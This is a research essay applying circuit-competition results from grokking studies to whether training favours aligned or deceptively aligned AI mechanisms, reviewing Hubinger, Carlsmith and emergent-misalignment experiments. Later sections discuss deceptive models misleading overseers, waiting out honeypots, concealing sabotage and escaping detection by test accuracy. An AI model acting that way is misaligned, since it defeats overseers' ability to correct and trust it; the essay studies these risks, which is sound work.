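One solution can exclude another even when the two share parts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (April 2026) reported a case in which the outcome depends on which circuit forms first, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain moves at random among ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the network has to predict the next state.

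The network can generalise to unseen chains by checking what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or it can identify which training chain the sequence comes from and use the probabilities it stored for that chain. Once fully developed, both solutions use the first attention layer to look at the previous state, and they differ mainly in the later layers. In the networks trained on handwritten characters, the solutions shared the second layer instead.

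The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network starts to memorise first and the generalising circuit doesn't form. With more chains, the generalising circuit forms first. When Gibson and colleagues trained networks from 64 random seeds on 94 chains, the generalising circuit either formed early or hadn't formed after 50,000 steps.

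They explain the sharpness with a gate between two circuits:

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

The two terms on the right are the circuits' predictions, and ϑ, between 0 and 1, is the share given to circuit *a*. Gradient descent raises ϑ whenever *a* gives the correct next state a higher probability than *b* does. ϑ also multiplies the gradient that reaches *a*, and 1 − ϑ multiplies the gradient that reaches *b*, so a small early lead speeds up learning in one circuit and slows it in the other. If ϑ adjusts quickly enough, the leading circuit can win even if the other would have become the better predictor.

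Two interventions support this explanation. Shrinking the gradient in the part of the first layer that the generalising circuit needs roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. The first is especially informative because it changed how quickly the generalising circuit formed without changing what the network could compute. Song and Ye's comparison of memorisation and generalisation times in arithmetic also suggested a race between the two, but they didn't slow down one circuit on its own.

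The solution that forms first may not last. A network that recognises a chain from training can predict well from a shorter sequence than one that generalises, so memorising gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with between 94 and about 7,000 chains, networks generalise first but memorise if training lasts long enough. Above about 7,000, they can't store and retrieve the chains reliably, so they keep generalising. By this account, even the runs that generalised with 94 chains should eventually have memorised them.

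The same components can also support either memorisation or generalisation. The memorising circuit condenses a sequence into a list of numbers, which later layers use to recall the right chain. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that could work only this way. The network also generalised when there were very many chains and the list had about 100 numbers, enough to hold every transition probability. We therefore can't tell whether a circuit memorises just from the components it uses.

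### Trimming a single circuit

A small circuit that emerges late may not have replaced anything. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes numbers between neighbouring points of a graph, to find shortest distances. The training penalised the sum of the absolute weights. A search for the connections the network relied on then found a circuit of 10 out of 18,240. On its own, the circuit did as well as the full network, and removing it raised the test error from about 0.06 to about 22,000.

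The full network already generalised after about 1,000 passes through the data, almost as soon as its training loss settled. But the ten connections didn't generalise by themselves until about pass 3,000. Until then, the network used a larger circuit that also generalised, and the penalty gradually trimmed it. The connections that disappeared had been necessary to that circuit. He and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, in which regularisation removed separate "vestigial circuits" that memorised answers or used rules of thumb.

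The network never had a phase of memorising without generalising, so it isn't a counterexample to replacement in grokking. But it shows a problem with tracing the final circuit back through training, as Merrill and colleagues did. If we tracked only the ten final connections, the solution would seem to emerge at pass 3,000, even though the network had been solving the task since pass 1,000. Two other facts support replacement in the parity network: its test accuracy rose late, and different neurons dominated before the rise and then shrank.

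He and colleagues also trained a network to find distances and, at the same time, to identify which points could be reached from a starting point. The network reused its internal distance for the second task instead of learning a separate procedure. It multiplied the distance by a negative number and added a constant, so points that were too far away counted as unreachable. The circuit for both tasks had 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for distances alone. Test accuracy on the second task was 100 per cent, so the shortcut couldn't be detected from the test results. The norm that a mechanism needs therefore depends on what the network already computes for other purposes.

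### The residue counted as memorisation

When a network contains both circuits, researchers have to decide which part of each logit comes from which. Varma and colleagues can recognise the generalising part in modular addition because the rotation algorithm's logits follow a known pattern, a sum of cosines of *a* + *b* − *c* for each answer *c*. They find the combination of these cosines that best fits the logits for every input pair and every answer, about 1.4 million numbers. They count everything left over as memorisation, because nobody knows what algorithm the network uses to memorise.

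The trouble is that both circuits raise the correct logit on the training pairs, so memorised answers partly look like the cosine patterns. We can calculate how much this matters in a simple case, which Varma and colleagues don't do. Suppose a network is a pure lookup table that gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for every training pair and leaves all other logits at 0. The measure then attributes to the rotation algorithm a correct logit of

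$$\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{D}{p^2}$$

where *p* is the modulus and *D* is the number of training pairs. With a modulus of 113 and 30 per cent of the pairs, this comes to 0.30. Almost a third of the correct logit would count as generalisation in a network that has learned no rule at all. The error is this large because the measure allows all 56 possible frequencies. If it allowed only five, as many as the network that Nanda and colleagues examined used, the figure would be about 0.03.

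Varma and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In semi-grokking runs, the memorising circuit's correct logits on the training data were sometimes strongly negative, which makes no sense for a circuit that gets those answers right. They also point out that the loss depends on how far the correct logit exceeds the others, not on its size alone. The residue also contains everything that isn't rotation, including partial rules such as swapping the two numbers, which Merrill and colleagues observed.

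The main evidence, from networks trained on random labels and from test accuracy in ungrokking, doesn't depend on this division. The flaw matters more for claims about networks that contain both circuits, such as the claim that the ratio of generalising to memorising logits rose steadily as the dataset grew.

### Competition over shared weights

Two solutions can compete even when they share weights, so competition doesn't require two complete, separate circuits. One solution can reduce the loss and so remove the gradient that would strengthen the other, as in the race between circuits in the Markov chain networks. The two can also require different behavior from the same component. For example, a first-layer head that attends to the label can't also attend fully to the preceding picture.

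Competition through weight decay changes more. Let *S* be the norm of the shared weights, and *A* and *B* the norms of the weights that only one solution uses. The toy model would give the two solutions squared norms of *S*² + *A*² and *S*² + *B*² and add them together. A real network incurs the penalty on the shared weights only once, so the total squared norm is

$$S^2+A^2+B^2$$

If *S*² is 3, *A*² is 1 and *B*² is 2, the solutions have squared norms of 4 and 5 separately, but 6 together instead of 9. Removing the second solution therefore lowers the total by 2, not 5. The first solution is still more efficient, but the pressure from weight decay to remove the second is weaker than the toy model suggests.

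This calculation assumes that both solutions can use the shared weights as they are. If one would work better with different values, the norm it needs depends on how strong the other is, so neither solution's efficiency can be defined independently of the other. Scaling up the shared weights to strengthen one solution also affects the other. If two solutions share most of their parts, as aligned and deceptive mechanisms might, any difference in norm has to come from the parts they don't share or from how each uses the shared ones.

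## The argument applied to aligned and deceptive mechanisms

We can apply circuit competition to AI deception by replacing the memorising and generalising circuits with a deceptive and an aligned mechanism. A network could behave well in training through either one. Gradient descent would first strengthen whichever mechanism the network learned sooner, and the more efficient one would eventually take over. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, but several people have drawn on parts of it.

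### What people have taken from grokking

In the interview with Filan, Varma gave two reasons why an alignment researcher might have cared about grokking in 2021. One was a surface resemblance. In grokking, a network that seems to be behaving normally suddenly starts to generalise very differently, which Filan compared to a network that "plays nice" until it realises it should take over the world. The other was that grokking was confusing, and explaining it might help show what kinds of program deep learning tends to find. Varma said the second reason was the one that interested him.

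A change in a deceptive system's behaviour may resemble grokking but have a different cause. In grokking, behaviour on new inputs changes because training has changed the weights, whereas a deceptive system could behave differently with the same weights because it has detected that training is over. Circuit competition might explain how training produced such a system, but it doesn't explain when the system would stop behaving as if it were aligned.

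The 2022 post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* proposes a route from grokking to deception. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own. The post starts with a system that has memorised a complicated policy, meaning what to do in each of a great many situations. A circuit that plans could be much simpler than this long list. At first, its plans might match the memorised policy only in some set of situations, $S$. Letting the planner handle those situations still makes the network simpler if

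$$K(\text{policy on }S) > K(\text{planner}) + K(S)$$

where $K$ is complexity and the last term is the complexity of specifying which situations to hand over. (The post gives this condition in words.) A better planner matches the policy in more situations and so takes over more of them.

So far, the post describes the usual competition between memorising and generalising. It then argues that training selects the planner only for matching the policy, so its preferences in other situations are arbitrary. If the planner does much better than the circuit it replaced, it may have spare capacity to work out how training selects it. It could then avoid being replaced by acting as if it had the intended goal.

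Grokking doesn't support that last step. A planner with the intended goal would also be simpler than a long list of memorised actions. This simplicity explains why a planner would replace the list, but it doesn't favour a deceptive planner over an aligned one. The author also concedes that a planner competing with other planners wouldn't have much room to consider anything except the task, and an aligned and a deceptive planner would be competing with each other.

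In the first reply to the post, LawrenceC objected that the work on grokking doesn't provide a mechanism for this story, because the setups that produce grokking differ in important ways from the training of large language models. LawrenceC drew the more general lesson that simple solutions that generalise often exist but need many parts of the network to fit together, and that regularisation favours them once there is enough data.

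In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger cites grokking as evidence that networks may converge to the same solution whatever happened early in training, a view he leans slightly towards. When an audience member reported that grokking disappeared without weight decay, Hubinger agreed that weight decay was probably the main cause. His reasons for expecting training to favour deception don't come from grokking.

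Varma and colleagues don't apply their theory to deception. They expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic networks too, but note that efficiency is harder to define there because a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, none of which fits the training data on its own. One of the paper's authors later wrote that the project had been "less useful for alignment than we hoped", though the team had expected research of this kind to succeed only some of the time.

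### Five premises and four cases

The full argument needs five premises:

1. The aligned and deceptive mechanisms fit the training data equally well.
2. They are separate enough for training to strengthen one while weakening the other.
3. One of them is more efficient, so it needs less parameter norm to produce the same logits.
4. Gradient descent learns one of them sooner than the other.
5. Training lasts long enough for efficiency to decide the outcome.

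Without equal fit, the mechanism that fits better can win even if it needs a larger norm, as happened when memorised labels displaced in-context learning. Without separability, the toy model has no separate circuits to compare. If both premises hold, there are four cases, depending on which mechanism is more efficient and which one gradient descent learns first. In the table, "short training" means the network already fits the data but the slower mechanism has hardly grown. "Long training" means the network has reached the lowest possible loss.

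| More efficient | Learned first | After short training | After long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Aligned | Deceptive | Deceptive | Aligned |
| Deceptive | Aligned | Aligned | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Each entry names the stronger mechanism. If κ is below 2, the weaker one keeps some strength after long training. If κ is above 2, the barrier at zero weight may prevent the late changes in the second and third rows.

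The amount of training matters only in those two rows, where the more efficient mechanism is slower to learn. More training removes the deceptive mechanism if the aligned one is more efficient, but it removes the aligned mechanism if the deceptive one is more efficient. Developers who didn't know which mechanism was more efficient therefore couldn't tell from the toy model whether to train for longer or stop early.

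### A difference of five per cent

Suppose the aligned mechanism has a norm of 1 and the deceptive mechanism has a norm of 1.05. If κ is below 2, Theorem D.4 gives

$$\frac{w_{\text{aligned}}}{w_{\text{deceptive}}}=1.05^{\,2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The ratio of the aligned mechanism's weight to the deceptive mechanism's is about 1.16 to 1 when κ is 1.2, and 6.4 to 1 when κ is 1.9. When κ is 2 or more, the aligned mechanism has all the weight. If the deceptive mechanism had the smaller norm, the same ratios would favour it instead.

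Using the settings of Varma and colleagues' simulation, which had 113 possible answers, we can calculate what these ratios mean for behaviour. When the two mechanisms favour different answers and κ is 1.2, the network gives the aligned mechanism's answer a probability of about 43 per cent and the deceptive mechanism's 22 per cent. The other 35 per cent is spread over the remaining 111 answers, because neither mechanism is strong enough alone to make the network confident. When κ is 1.9, the aligned mechanism's answer gets 99 per cent. The same small difference in norm can therefore have very little effect or almost completely determine the outcome, depending on κ, which nobody has measured for mechanisms like these.

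A small difference also takes longer to have its effect. When κ is exactly 2, and the less efficient mechanism has settled at full strength, the net pull on its rival is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(P_{\text{old}}^2-P_{\text{new}}^2\right)$$

where the two norms belong to the established mechanism and the one replacing it. With norms of 2 and 1, the difference in brackets is 3. With norms of 1.05 and 1, it is about 0.10. If each mechanism's weight is a product of two factors, as in the simulation, the second replacement takes about 29 times as long as the first from the same starting strength. Even if efficiency would eventually decide between an aligned and a deceptive mechanism, training might stop long before it did.

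Random variation could also outweigh a difference of 5 per cent. If aligned and deceptive mechanisms varied as much between random seeds as the circuits in Varma and colleagues' networks did, different training runs could converge to different mechanisms.

### Whether both mechanisms fit equally well

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model's own objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. A competent deceptive mechanism meets this condition on purpose.

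The case of aligned and deceptive mechanisms fits Theorem D.4's assumption of identical training logits better than grokking does. A memorising and a generalising circuit are usually confident about different examples, but a deceptive mechanism that imitates an aligned one closely enough would also match its confidence on each example.

Hubinger assumes that the training environment is demanding enough to require a full understanding of the intended goal, so aligned and deceptive models perform equally well in training. His example is a game-playing agent that learned to go right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right edge of the screen. Moving the coin corrects this. After enough such corrections, only models that fully understand the goal still perform perfectly, whether or not they have it as their own goal.

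Real training may stop well short of that point. A system that pursues a rough approximation of the intended goal will then make mistakes, while a deceptive one acts on everything it knows about what training rewards. Hubinger argues that the deceptive system would perform better in this situation, but this doesn't show that it would perform better than a system with exactly the intended goal.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that a deceptively aligned model can get a lower loss than an aligned one by exploiting an imperfectly specified training objective. For instance, it could mislead human overseers into giving positive feedback, which an aligned model wouldn't do.

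A few such errors could outweigh a small difference in efficiency. With κ at 2 and the simulation's weight decay, a mechanism with a norm of 1.05 has a minimum loss about 0.0027 higher than one with a norm of 1. At the minimum, the preferred answer's logit is nearly 11 higher than the others, so if an overseer mistakenly rewards a different answer on one example, the aligned mechanism's loss on that example is nearly 11. One such mistake in about 4,000 examples is enough to cancel the aligned mechanism's 5 per cent advantage in norm, if the deceptive mechanism predicts the mistakes perfectly.

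These errors would also favor other mechanisms. The comparison between job applicants that Hubinger borrows from Cotra includes sycophants as well as saints and schemers. A sycophant wants to please the employer and will say false things to do so, but has no further plan. A sycophantic mechanism would also be rewarded for misleading overseers, so the resulting lower loss isn't specifically evidence for a deceptive mechanism.

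### Why more data doesn't change the winner

In grokking, more data eventually makes the generalising circuit the more efficient one, because only the memorising circuit needs extra norm for new examples.

Aligned and deceptive mechanisms have no such crossing point as more data of the same kind is added. A deceptive mechanism that still expects correction gets each new training example right by the same reasoning as before, so it needs no more parameter norm, and neither does the aligned mechanism. Whichever was more efficient with a million examples would still be more efficient with a billion. This is an inference from Varma and colleagues' argument, which covers only memorising and generalising circuits. It assumes there is already enough data for both mechanisms to be more efficient than memorisation.

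Much of the evidence for the efficiency theory depends on the crossing. Ungrokking, the best test of the theory in arithmetic, has no direct counterpart here, because removing ordinary examples would not change the relative efficiency of an aligned and a deceptive mechanism.

The data that could change the balance between the aligned and deceptive mechanisms are examples that the deceptive one misclassifies as coming after training, which gives it a high loss. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) draws a formal analogy between deceptive alignment and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. In the analogy, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptively aligned one, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ behaves uncooperatively. More examples from the training distribution can distinguish the two models only if some of them resemble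 $x^*$.

What happens next depends on how the mechanism adapts. It might store each misjudged example as an exception, much as a memorising circuit stores answers. If the deceptive mechanism starts with a norm of $P_0$ and each exception adds $c^2$ to its squared norm, it becomes less efficient than the aligned mechanism once the number of exceptions exceeds

$$m_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}^2-P_0^2}{c^2}$$

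If the aligned mechanism has a norm of 1.05 and the deceptive one a norm of 1, and each exception adds 0.001 to the deceptive mechanism's squared norm, the two norms become equal after about 103 misjudged examples. The outcome therefore depends on the number of these examples, which could be tiny even in a very large dataset.

But the deceptive mechanism might need only one general change. Hubinger discusses honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have a safe opportunity to misbehave. He expects them to expose some early deceptive models, but he thinks retraining on the results would mostly make a model more cautious, so that it waits until it is surer that training is over. A single adjustment of this kind could cover thousands of examples, in which case the norm would rise at most once and the crossing might never occur.

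Greater caution would at least make the deceptive mechanism misbehave in fewer situations. If it never encountered convincing evidence that training was over, it would always behave as intended, despite its different goal. Honeypots could therefore make a system safer without strengthening its aligned mechanism, though that safety would depend on the system never encountering such evidence.

### The missing test set

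In a grokking experiment, test accuracy shows which circuit is dominant. But an aligned mechanism and a competent deceptive one would both do well on held-out examples, so test accuracy wouldn't change if one replaced the other late in training.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking occurs mainly when the weights that give a low loss on the training examples differ from those that give a low loss on held-out examples. ("Misalignment" here refers to the mismatch between these two regions, not to the goals of AI systems.) When the regions largely coincide, changes to weight decay, learning rate or initial weights can't produce grokking on their own. The aligned and deceptive solutions both give a low loss on the training examples and on ordinary held-out examples, so a switch between them could happen without the late rise in accuracy by which researchers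 recognise grokking.

Parameter norm could be an alternative signal, since it should fall when a more efficient mechanism replaces a less efficient one. In the toy model with κ at 2, replacing a mechanism of norm 1.05 with one of norm 1 lowers the total norm by about 4 per cent. In a large network, most of the norm would come from other abilities, so the same fall would be harder to notice. Even a clear fall wouldn't show which mechanism had replaced the other, because either could be the more efficient one.

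A proper counterpart to test accuracy would measure behaviour when the deceptive mechanism no longer predicts correction, but those conditions are hard to create. In modular addition, Varma and colleagues knew the correct answer for every pair of numbers, so they could check any network at any point in training.

### Whether the two mechanisms are separable

The toy model's separate circuits were already a simplification for grokking. Varma told Filan that real memorising and generalising circuits definitely don't use separate sets of weights. Much of the network's norm comes from the same weights when it is memorising as after it has generalised, and the overlap is far greater than chance. He thinks this is probably because some weights start out larger than others and both circuits learn to use them.

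An aligned and a deceptive mechanism would probably share much more than a rotation circuit and a lookup table do, since those two have little in common as methods. Hubinger suggests picturing a model as a world model, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and an objective. Both mechanisms need essentially the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so in this simplified picture only their objectives differ.

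When the aligned and deceptive mechanisms share most of their norm, their total norms differ little unless their unshared weights differ greatly in norm. Suppose shared weights account for 99 per cent of the aligned mechanism's squared norm. If the deceptive mechanism's unshared weights had twice the squared norm of the aligned mechanism's, its total norm would be only 0.5 per cent larger. For its total norm to be 5 per cent larger, its unshared weights would need more than eleven times the squared norm of the aligned mechanism's.

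The difference can still matter. If the shared weights stay the same whichever mechanism wins, only the unshared weights compete. In the last example, the norms of the unshared weights differ by 41 per cent, although the norms of the whole mechanisms differ by only 0.5 per cent.

The relevant κ changes as well. Suppose each mechanism's own weights occupy a single layer, and the output of the shared layers is proportional to their input. Doubling a mechanism's own weights then doubles its effect on the logits, so κ is 1, even in a deep network. If the deceptive mechanism's own weights need twice the squared norm, the theorem gives a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of the aligned mechanism, and both survive. If we instead treated the mechanisms as two whole circuits in a ReLU network with several layers, κ would be at least 2 and only one would survive. The prediction therefore depends on which weights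 we count as shared and which as belonging to each mechanism.

Adding the two mechanisms' logits, as the toy model does, may be the wrong picture in any case. It describes a network that plans twice, once for each goal, and then combines the two recommendations. If there is only one planner, any combining would happen earlier, among the goals. Suppose the network has two goals with weights in the ratio of 1.16 to 1, or about 54 and 46 per cent, and can choose among three actions:

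| Action | Value for intended goal | Value for other goal | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Two separate planners would recommend A and B respectively, so the sum of their logits would favour one of these and give no support to C. A single planner with both goals would choose C. Predicting behaviour therefore requires knowing how the network combines the goals as well as how strong each one is. A system with only one goal has nothing to combine, so a ratio such as 1.16 to 1 doesn't describe it.

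The deceptive mechanism might depend on part of the aligned one, because it has to predict what an aligned system would do in order to imitate it. A network could use the same components to predict the intended behaviour and to produce it, with another component that checks whether training is still going on. Weakening the aligned mechanism would then also damage the deceptive one. The training check would be the most clearly separate component, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* suggests that a method that can detect how a model inferred that it was in training should transfer well to detecting deceptive alignment.

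Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking assumes that there are no circuits between memorising and generalising ones, which is why test performance changes sharply. But there may be many intermediate forms between aligned and deceptive mechanisms. Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of aligned model, one with the intended goal built in and one that aims to find out what its designers want and do it. He also says that training almost certainly won't produce exactly one type, and that real systems will probably be a messy mixture. A system could pursue the intended goal in most situations and another goal in a few, or care about both to varying degrees. Training might then move a network from mostly aligned to mostly deceptive, or back, through a series of small changes to the same mechanism.

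## Which mechanism would need less parameter norm

Nobody has measured how much parameter norm an aligned or a deceptive mechanism needs. The existing arguments are mostly about simplicity and speed. A deceptive mechanism might be simpler because it can have almost any goal, but slower because it requires more computation. To draw conclusions about efficiency, these arguments would also have to show how simplicity or speed relates to parameter norm.

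### A simpler goal

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger makes the case for deception by comparing only the objectives of aligned and deceptive models, since he assumes that the rest is much the same. An aligned mechanism has to specify the intended goal, or at least something that reliably picks it out, such as "whatever this person wants". A deceptive mechanism can have almost any goal that extends beyond training, such as getting more gold coins or paperclips, because behaving well for now helps it achieve that goal later.

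Only one objective matches the intended goal exactly, and some others point to it, but a huge number of long-term goals could lead to deception. If training favours simple objectives, it can pick the simplest of these long-term goals. A more complicated intended goal makes the aligned objective longer but not the simplest deceptive one, so Hubinger expects training to favour deception once the intended goal is complicated enough. This argument assumes that training reaches the simplest solution whatever happens early on.

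The argument is weaker when the intended goal is simple. Hubinger guesses that models trained only to predict text won't be deceptive, mainly because "predict the world" is such a simple objective.

### What a deceptive mechanism still has to know

Joe Carlsmith replies in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that the saving is probably very small. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes no more than a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

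Even that overstates the case for the deceptive mechanism, which also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest system in training. Both mechanisms therefore store the concept in their world model, and the aligned one only has to mark it as the goal.

Hubinger's partial answer is that a deceptive network could work out what training rewards each time it runs, so that this knowledge exists only in its activations (the temporary numbers a network computes for each input) and not in its weights. This would save the most parameter norm if the world model were very compact, say a few laws of physics from which the network derived everything else. Large language models don't seem to work like that. They store a lot of specific knowledge about people and what people want, which an aligned model could also use.

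Marking one concept rather than another as the goal may still take more parameters. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts, in which the goal is specified by its entry number. If the intended goal is entry 12,634 and some goal that leads to deception is among the first 100, the deceptive goal takes fewer digits to specify. But even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, an entry number needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the aligned mechanism would need at most about 50 extra parameters in a model with a trillion parameters.

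If training were sensitive to such small differences, it should also produce some strange goals. A network trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would make the intended goal easier to learn too.

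### Length, time and norm

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a network's algorithm. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses, partly because code length depends on the choice of programming language. Weight decay penalises neither of these directly. The following examples show how description length, running time and norm can change separately:

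| Change to a mechanism | Description length | Running time | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one step ten times with the same weights | Almost the same | Ten times as long | The same |
| Run one step ten times with a separate copy of the weights each time | Almost the same | Ten times as long | About three times as large |
| Halve every weight in a ReLU network without constant terms | Almost the same | The same | Half as large |

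In the last case, the network still gives the same answers, but with less confidence.

Norm does follow description length under some conditions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves this for looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Every weight must be a multiple of some fixed number δ, so no weight can be tiny without being zero. A network with a small norm therefore has few nonzero weights, and much of its information lies in which weights those are. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the same function, then for very large $K$ the smallest possible norm satisfies

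$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

A program of a million bits corresponds to about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

This gives some support to reading Hubinger's argument as one about parameter norm. But Musat's result describes the best possible network, which training may not find, and the approximation could easily be off by more than the difference between two goals. If the formula were exact, 50 extra bits in a billion-bit program would add fewer than two weights of the smallest size.

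Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot for networks that don't loop, which links the smallest norm to the number of elementary yes-or-no operations in the smallest logic circuit that approximates the function. Extra computation in such a network can therefore require extra norm, even if a short program could describe that computation.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) connects norm to description length in another way. If the weights follow a normal distribution, minimising the number of bits needed to write them down also minimises their norm. However, this measures the length of the list of weights rather than of the algorithm they carry out, so halving every weight saves about one bit per weight without changing the algorithm.

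The norm needed to mark a concept as a goal may have nothing to do with the length of its database entry. Carlsmith doesn't calculate it, but we can in a simple case. Suppose the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and the concept appears there with strength $s$. For the concept to have an effect of size $r$ on the network's choices, the connecting weights need a norm of at least

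$$\frac{r}{s}$$

Using a concept with a strength of 10 takes a tenth of the parameter norm of using one with a strength of 1, however complicated either concept is. Weight decay would then favour goals built on concepts that the network already represents strongly. The intended goal could be one of these because it matters throughout training, but so could some of the goals that lead to deception.

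A tiny saving in norm could still determine which mechanism eventually dominates. Suppose the deceptive goal needs one connecting weight and the aligned goal needs 51 of the same size. If nothing else in the network changes, only these connections compete, and the aligned mechanism's connections have about seven times the norm of the deceptive mechanism's. With κ = 1, Theorem D.4 implies that the deceptive mechanism is 51 times as strong as the aligned one at the lowest loss.

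But the pressure towards that outcome would be very weak. If each of the 50 extra weights has a size of 0.02, together they add only 0.02 to the squared norm. With the penalty strength from Varma and colleagues' simulation, this raises the loss by 0.00005, about a fiftieth of the difference in the earlier example, where the norms were 5 per cent apart.

### Extra reasoning

A deceptive mechanism has to infer that behaving well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the threat of correction has passed. Carlsmith thinks the inference is fairly easy for a capable system but the checking could be hard. He compares the checking to planning a coup in a state where the police monitor everyone and stage fake opportunities to rebel.

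A deceptive system has more work to do if it also sabotages its designers' projects while it waits, because it has to conceal the sabotage. Similarly, a murderer has to invent a story about the night of the murder and keep it consistent, while an innocent person only has to remember what they did. The system can avoid most of this work by doing nothing suspicious until it has a clear opportunity.

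Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation the reasoning needs with the parameters a simpler goal frees up. In a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence, ten steps spent deciding to play along are about 0.1 per cent of the computation. The simpler goal frees up at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters, using his estimate of a million parameters per concept. He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but adds that both effects could easily be negligible next to larger ones, such as when training happens to stop.

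Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are slower but doubts that training will favour speed enough to prevent them. He argues that larger models do better partly because they can do more computation, and cites as evidence the dip in double descent, where networks are only just large enough to fit their training data. But a wider network can do more at each step without taking more steps, so this evidence is more about size than running time.

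Extra reasoning makes a circuit less efficient only if it needs extra parameter norm. Weight decay depends on the size of the weights, not on how often the network uses them. A language model that reasons in writing uses the same weights for every word, so a few more sentences of scheming take more time but no additional norm. Weight decay therefore wouldn't discourage those sentences, though training that rewards short answers would.

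In a single pass through a network that doesn't loop, each step needs its own weights. The ten steps in Carlsmith's example amount to one layer of computation. If all layers have equal norms and the reasoning needs a whole extra layer, the squared norm rises by 0.1 per cent and the norm by 0.05 per cent. The increase could be much smaller, because most of the layer would be free for other work. It could be close to zero if the network reuses the planning ability it needs for ordinary tasks, as Hubinger expects, but Carlsmith thinks the additional reasoning might need some parameters of its own.

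A network could save time by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it again for every input. The stored conclusion would take up weights, which would add to the parameter norm. Carlsmith suggests that gradient descent might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. Weight decay would favor this, since a goal that no longer affects the training logits still adds to the norm. The network would then be trying to do well in training for its own sake, which is different from having the intended goal.

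### Two ways of learning to give bad advice

The closest measurement so far compares broad and narrow misbehaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code also became malicious in unrelated conversations. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad behaviour when they could have learned only the narrow task.

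The team's forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes training a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The trained model gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions and gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that was bad only at medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when just a sixth of the examples were bad. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

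They succeeded by penalising any change in the model's answers to questions outside medicine. They measured the change from the original chat model using the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training on the bad advice doesn't produce it.

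The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to one layer. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The others were a small and a larger low-rank adapter, each a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights. For each kind of addition, they compared a narrow solution trained with the penalty to a general solution trained without it.

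To compare efficiency, they scaled each trained addition up and down and measured the loss on the bad-advice data at each norm. The general solution had a lower loss after accounting for norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

This measure combines two advantages that circuit-competition models keep separate. The general solution needs less norm and also fits the training data better, so gradient descent could favor it even without weight decay. The premise that both solutions fit equally well doesn't hold here, so the experiment can't isolate the contribution of norm.

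The comparison may also somewhat disadvantage the narrow solution, which was trained to satisfy the extra penalty as well as fit the bad advice. Scaling a finished solution to a smaller norm doesn't show how well a narrow solution could perform if it were optimised for that norm.

### Noise and the return to the general solution

Soligo and colleagues also tested how well each solution withstands small changes. They replaced an addition $x$ with

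$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$, and ε sets the amount of noise. If $y$ has the same norm as $x$, the result does too, so the change affects only direction. With ε = 0.6, for example, the new addition is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.6 times the noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster than that of the general solution for all three kinds of addition.

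They then took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad advice. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned again. This partly addresses the worry about fairness, because training without the penalty could have improved the narrow solution but moved away from it instead.

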